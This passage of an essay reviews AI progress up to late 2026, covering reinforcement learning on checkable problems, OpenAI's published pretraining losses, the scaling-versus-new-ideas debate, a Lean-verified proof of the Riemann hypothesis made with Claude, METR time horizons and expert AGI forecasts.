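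The later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning with problems that a program can check. The model writes many attempts at a math problem, for example, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then adjusts the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. If $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt and $R(x,y)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, training tries to raise

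$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

which is the model's average success rate. Gato's training rewarded it for matching a teacher's recorded action. This formula contains no teacher, only a check on the result, so the model can become better than anyone whose work it has read.

The method needs a model that already succeeds now and then. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a chance of

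$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$$

of producing at least one success to learn from. A network that had never learned to predict text would write gibberish, never succeed and learn nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on pretraining and could not replace it.

Models trained this way write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalled in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw its first convincing results in mid-2023, in a project called "RLSlow". A longer chain uses more computing power on each question, known as *test-time compute*, so developers can now improve answers after training as well as during it.

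The harness turns such a model into an agent by letting it run programs, read the results, open files, start helper agents and keep notes that would not fit in its context window.

### A stall and a sprint in pretraining

To judge how much plain scaling contributed, one needs to separate pretraining from everything added later. OpenAI made this easier on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well its models predict text before any later training. The measure is *log-perplexity*:

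$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p\left(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is the same kind of loss that the scaling formulas of 2022 predicted. The quantity $e^{-\ell}$ is easier to picture, because it is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

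| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

After GPT-4, the loss barely improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from the chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

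The models still improved a great deal in those years. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On the combined index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's score rose another eight points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro that December.

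Epoch AI also found that capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived. But within the same few months, developers increased test-time compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, so the timing can't show how much each change contributed.

Pretraining then improved quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the fall in loss at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Even the slower rate overstates progress in the earlier period. It adds up to a fall of about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, less than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone.

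Ordinary scaling should not produce such a bend. In the 2022 formula, the part of the loss due to a network's limited size is $A/N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is that size. If developers multiply $N$ by the same factor $g$ every year, this part of the loss is multiplied by $g^{-\alpha}$ every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall faster, developers would need faster growth, better methods or both.

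On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered an undramatic explanation that combined research and computing power. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and quickly use computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. Much of the sprint could therefore be OpenAI catching up, and a rough calculation supports this reading. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is faster than 0.022 but much slower than 0.156.

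The bend might also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which affects a loss averaged over tokens. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

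In September 2026, Patel and Han separated some of the causes in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using every pairing of public training data and public model designs from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined reduction was about 44-fold.

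Much of the data gain came from better selection of web pages, which takes research as well as volume. De Freitas had put "INNOVATIVE DATA" on his list, so this result fits his thread better than it fits the slogan. But it may not carry over to the largest models. The biggest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, about 370 times fewer than Gato, and small networks benefit most from careful selection because they have no spare capacity for low-quality pages. Patel and Han also thought the new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

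The claim that size, data and computing power would drive progress is about half right. Every important gain used more computing power than the one before, but for almost three years OpenAI made most of its progress without better pretraining.

### Scaling or new ideas

Pachocki regards all of this as one process. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that the field's many methods mostly *harness* intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Reasoning models fit that description fairly well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, not hand-written rules, to make pretrained networks better at reasoning they could already do occasionally, and they improved further with more practice and longer answers.

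The ingredients were also familiar in 2022. Reinforcement learning was decades old, researchers were already discussing chain-of-thought prompting, and de Freitas had included "on/offline" learning in his list. Gwern expected large gains from written-out reasoning and from training models on their own best answers, and named mathematics as a possible surprise because theorem proving looked close to a sudden improvement.

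The same OpenAI figures also support the view that reasoning was a new idea. Enlarging pretraining alone would not have turned GPT-4o into o3 at the same loss. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the laws that predict loss don't predict this gain. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research that made those laws famous and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Somebody had to discover that this stage could be scaled up, and OpenAI did not have convincing results until a year after de Freitas declared the game over.

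Marcus (February 2025) called test-time compute "a new thing to try to scale" in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Both sides could accept this description, since researchers found something new and more computing power then made it work better. Whether de Freitas was right depends on whether one gives more weight to the discovery or to the added computing power.

| What counts as scaling | How the claim has done since 2022 |
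|---|---|
| A larger network and more data, trained only to predict | Badly, because OpenAI's main gains from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training |
| The same, plus more computing power for reinforcement learning and reasoning | Well where a program can check the result, uncertain elsewhere |
| Any improvement to a network that learns from data | Very well, but almost nothing could have counted against it |

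The middle definition is the most useful because it covers what de Freitas listed and, under it, the scale-alone claim could turn out to be false. The claim would be false if extra practice and longer reasoning stopped helping while models were still well below human ability at tasks that no program can grade. Even on this definition, nobody has confirmed the claim, because it was about reaching AGI and AGI has not arrived.

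The claim that no new paradigm was needed looks stronger than the slogan about scale. Reasoning models combined existing methods, and they are still neural networks that learn from data and produce one token at a time. In 2022 Scott Alexander gave only a 40% chance of AGI without a new paradigm, and Marcus gave 10%. Anyone who held those views should probably have raised their estimate since. LeCun could reply that he had allowed for a few missing concepts "around the corner", and that reasoning by reinforcement learning was one of them.

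### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers and confirmed the proof the next day. They also checked that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis and that the code did not exploit a bug in Lean, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

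People had complained that Gato only copied programs that could already do its tasks. That complaint does not apply to Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because Claude had no earlier proof to copy. The proof also came much sooner than expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) titled his piece *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as mere repeaters of text.

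In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misread it. He wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and that current AI probably could not have done it alone. A true AGI, he added, would not have needed such guidance.

Marcus was right to correct the impression that somebody had typed in the problem and received a proof. But human guidance isn't always so important. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Marcus's point about AGI is weaker, because almost no one could have proved the hypothesis, even with guidance. A system's failure to prove it alone therefore can't show that the system falls short of people, and everyday work would be a better test.

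The originality of the proof matters more to the 2022 argument about scale. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Written out in ordinary mathematical prose, the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody has yet worked out its main ideas. If it contains a new concept of the kind Tao described, it will be hard to argue that language models lack something basic to creative thought. But critics can say that Claude showed persistence and wide knowledge rather than inventiveness if the proof only combines known techniques on an enormous scale.

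### Symbols inside and outside the network

Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus recommends, with explicit statements and strict rules. A simple calculation shows how much a proof of this length depends on it. Suppose a model got each line right with a probability of 99.9999%, and that errors were independent. Over 17 million lines it would make 17 errors on average, and the chance of making none would be

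$$e^{-17} \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 24 million. No plausible improvement in a network's own accuracy would make such a proof trustworthy without a checker.

Marcus could therefore call Claude and Lean together a hybrid system. De Freitas could point out that the rules are in a separate program that Claude learned to use, which is close to what he meant when he called symbols tools in the world. Both descriptions are accurate. The evidence suggests that a network can learn to write long, strictly correct symbolic arguments, but it also shows that rule-based software still does something networks do poorly.

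Some researchers think symbolic methods deserve a larger role. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It solved 13% of the public puzzles at a cost of about $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the previous year's winning neural system, the combined system scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone.

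This is good evidence that symbolic search can be useful and take little compute. It is weaker evidence that AGI needs symbolic search, because combining any two programs that make different mistakes often improves results. Case and Danger themselves do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. On present evidence, de Freitas was mostly right that researchers did not have to build symbols into the network, but he was too dismissive of what symbolic programs could add from outside it.

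### Longer tasks and stubborn failures

METR also measures how long a task an AI agent can handle, based on the time skilled people take to do it rather than the time the model runs. The tasks are mostly in software. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

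METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, the update discussed in *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that pace held for a year after Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach about 50 hours. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with the Gemini agents that worked for 27 hours to win *Minecraft*. In 2022 LeCun listed long-term planning among the things that machines still had to learn. Agents now plan well enough to finish many long tasks, although the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time.

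Later models also fail in strange ways. In November 2026, Willison quoted the developer Theo Browne's account of using GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of the time. Browne had asked it to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, it stopped to ask him which of two obscure file names one of its own helpers should write to, which he had no way of knowing. A person able to run a team of helpers for two hours would hardly ask such a question. This resembles the mixture of brilliance and nonsense that Marcus had noticed in Gato, though the tasks have become far harder.

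Progress has also been uneven across tests. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, some recent gains reflect practice at particular kinds of work more than a general rise in ability, which is the doubt Shanahan had raised about Gato.

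Williams gave an everyday example of the same concern, suggesting that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A program can't check whether a wedding plan is right. Physical work is also harder to check than code, and a humanoid robot's mistakes have worse consequences than a program's failure.

Lifelong learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, remains another gap. Jacob Andreas said in 2022 that larger models would not gain it from size alone, but Gwern predicted that it would come naturally to large models that kept training while in use. Gwern later wrote that research supported this prediction but nobody was using the approach in practice.

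### What Marcus and LeCun said later

In late 2022, Marcus said that scaling might fail if the world had too little data or computing power, or if some important tasks did not improve with scale. As a possible example of such a task, he cited a test of implied meaning, such as understanding that "I wore gloves" means "no" as an answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6%, and size made little difference for most models. Marcus thought that a permanent ceiling near 80% on even one such task could end the case for scaling.

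The test was better evidence than a list of mistakes because it compared models of different sizes, but one year's best score can't establish an upper limit. Image models can now easily draw a horse riding an astronaut, another of Marcus's examples. Neither data nor computing power had run out by late 2026. Patel and Han still consider data a serious question, because the web is not growing fast enough to supply larger models and they did not test whether text written by AI can replace web text.

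In February 2025 Marcus quoted the old tweet by de Freitas, who had since left DeepMind, to argue that pure scaling had failed. Elon Musk's company had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computing power used for Grok 2, but Marcus pointed out that its output still described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. He expected reasoning models to do well in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate unlimited checked examples, and to do badly in the open-ended real world.

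That forecast has proved more accurate than his claim about scaling. The largest advances since then have come in mathematics and code, as he expected, though they went much further than the "mild improvements" he said the companies were achieving. His description of pretraining also matches OpenAI's flat losses from 2023 to 2025. But if OpenAI failed to carry out larger training runs properly, those losses don't show that larger runs would not have helped. GPT-4.5 suggests that they did help, and in 2026 pretraining improved faster than ever.

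Yudkowsky described nearly the same limit as Marcus but found it alarming. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If Yudkowsky is right, the restriction to checkable tasks matters less than Marcus supposed, because AI could help find the methods that are still missing.

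In December 2025, Marcus declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that leading researchers had come to agree with him, and he called for neurosymbolic AI, world models and more use of cognitive science. He had argued that language models would never be reliable enough for AGI, however much data they were trained on. Incidents like Browne's still lend his argument some support. But his announcement was badly timed, because OpenAI's pretraining began its fastest improvement about two months later.

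LeCun was equally firm in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, he said there was "absolutely no way" that the type of language model then known would reach human intelligence, because it could not plan, reason or understand the physical world. He also said that scaling was "saturating" and that no robot came close to a cat's or dog's understanding of its surroundings.

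LeCun's remark about saturation has the same weakness as Marcus's, and now that models prove famous theorems, it is hard to maintain that they can't reason. The part about the physical world is still plausible. His main prediction is also hard to score because he qualified it with "the type that we know today". Reasoning models still write one token at a time, but they learn through trial and error as well as from text, so he could count them as a new type and still claim to have been right.

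### Expert dates in late 2026

The people who know these systems best still disagree by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, though not necessarily as well as the best experts.

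If Legg's 65% is spread over the 13 months from late November so that each month carries the same risk, the even-odds point comes after

$$13 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.35)} \approx 8.6$$

months, in August 2027. That is within weeks of the latest Metaculus median for weak AGI. The agreement is partly accidental, because the Metaculus question still requires an agent to master Montezuma's Revenge.

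The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Most people would fail that test, so Hassabis expects a much stronger system than the one Legg predicts, and not much later.

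The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). By then, machines could take over human work as a whole, presumably including physical work, where progress has been slower. Legg's 65% and Erdil's 2040 are compatible if many years separate an AI that thinks about as well as a typical person from machines that can do every job.

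The disagreement is clearer between forecasts that use similar standards. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate itself and produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Whether that is a good reason depends on how far skill at checkable problems carries over to other human work. The experts on the LEAP panel evidently expected it to carry over slowly, since their median forecast in June for their own demanding version of AGI was 2050.
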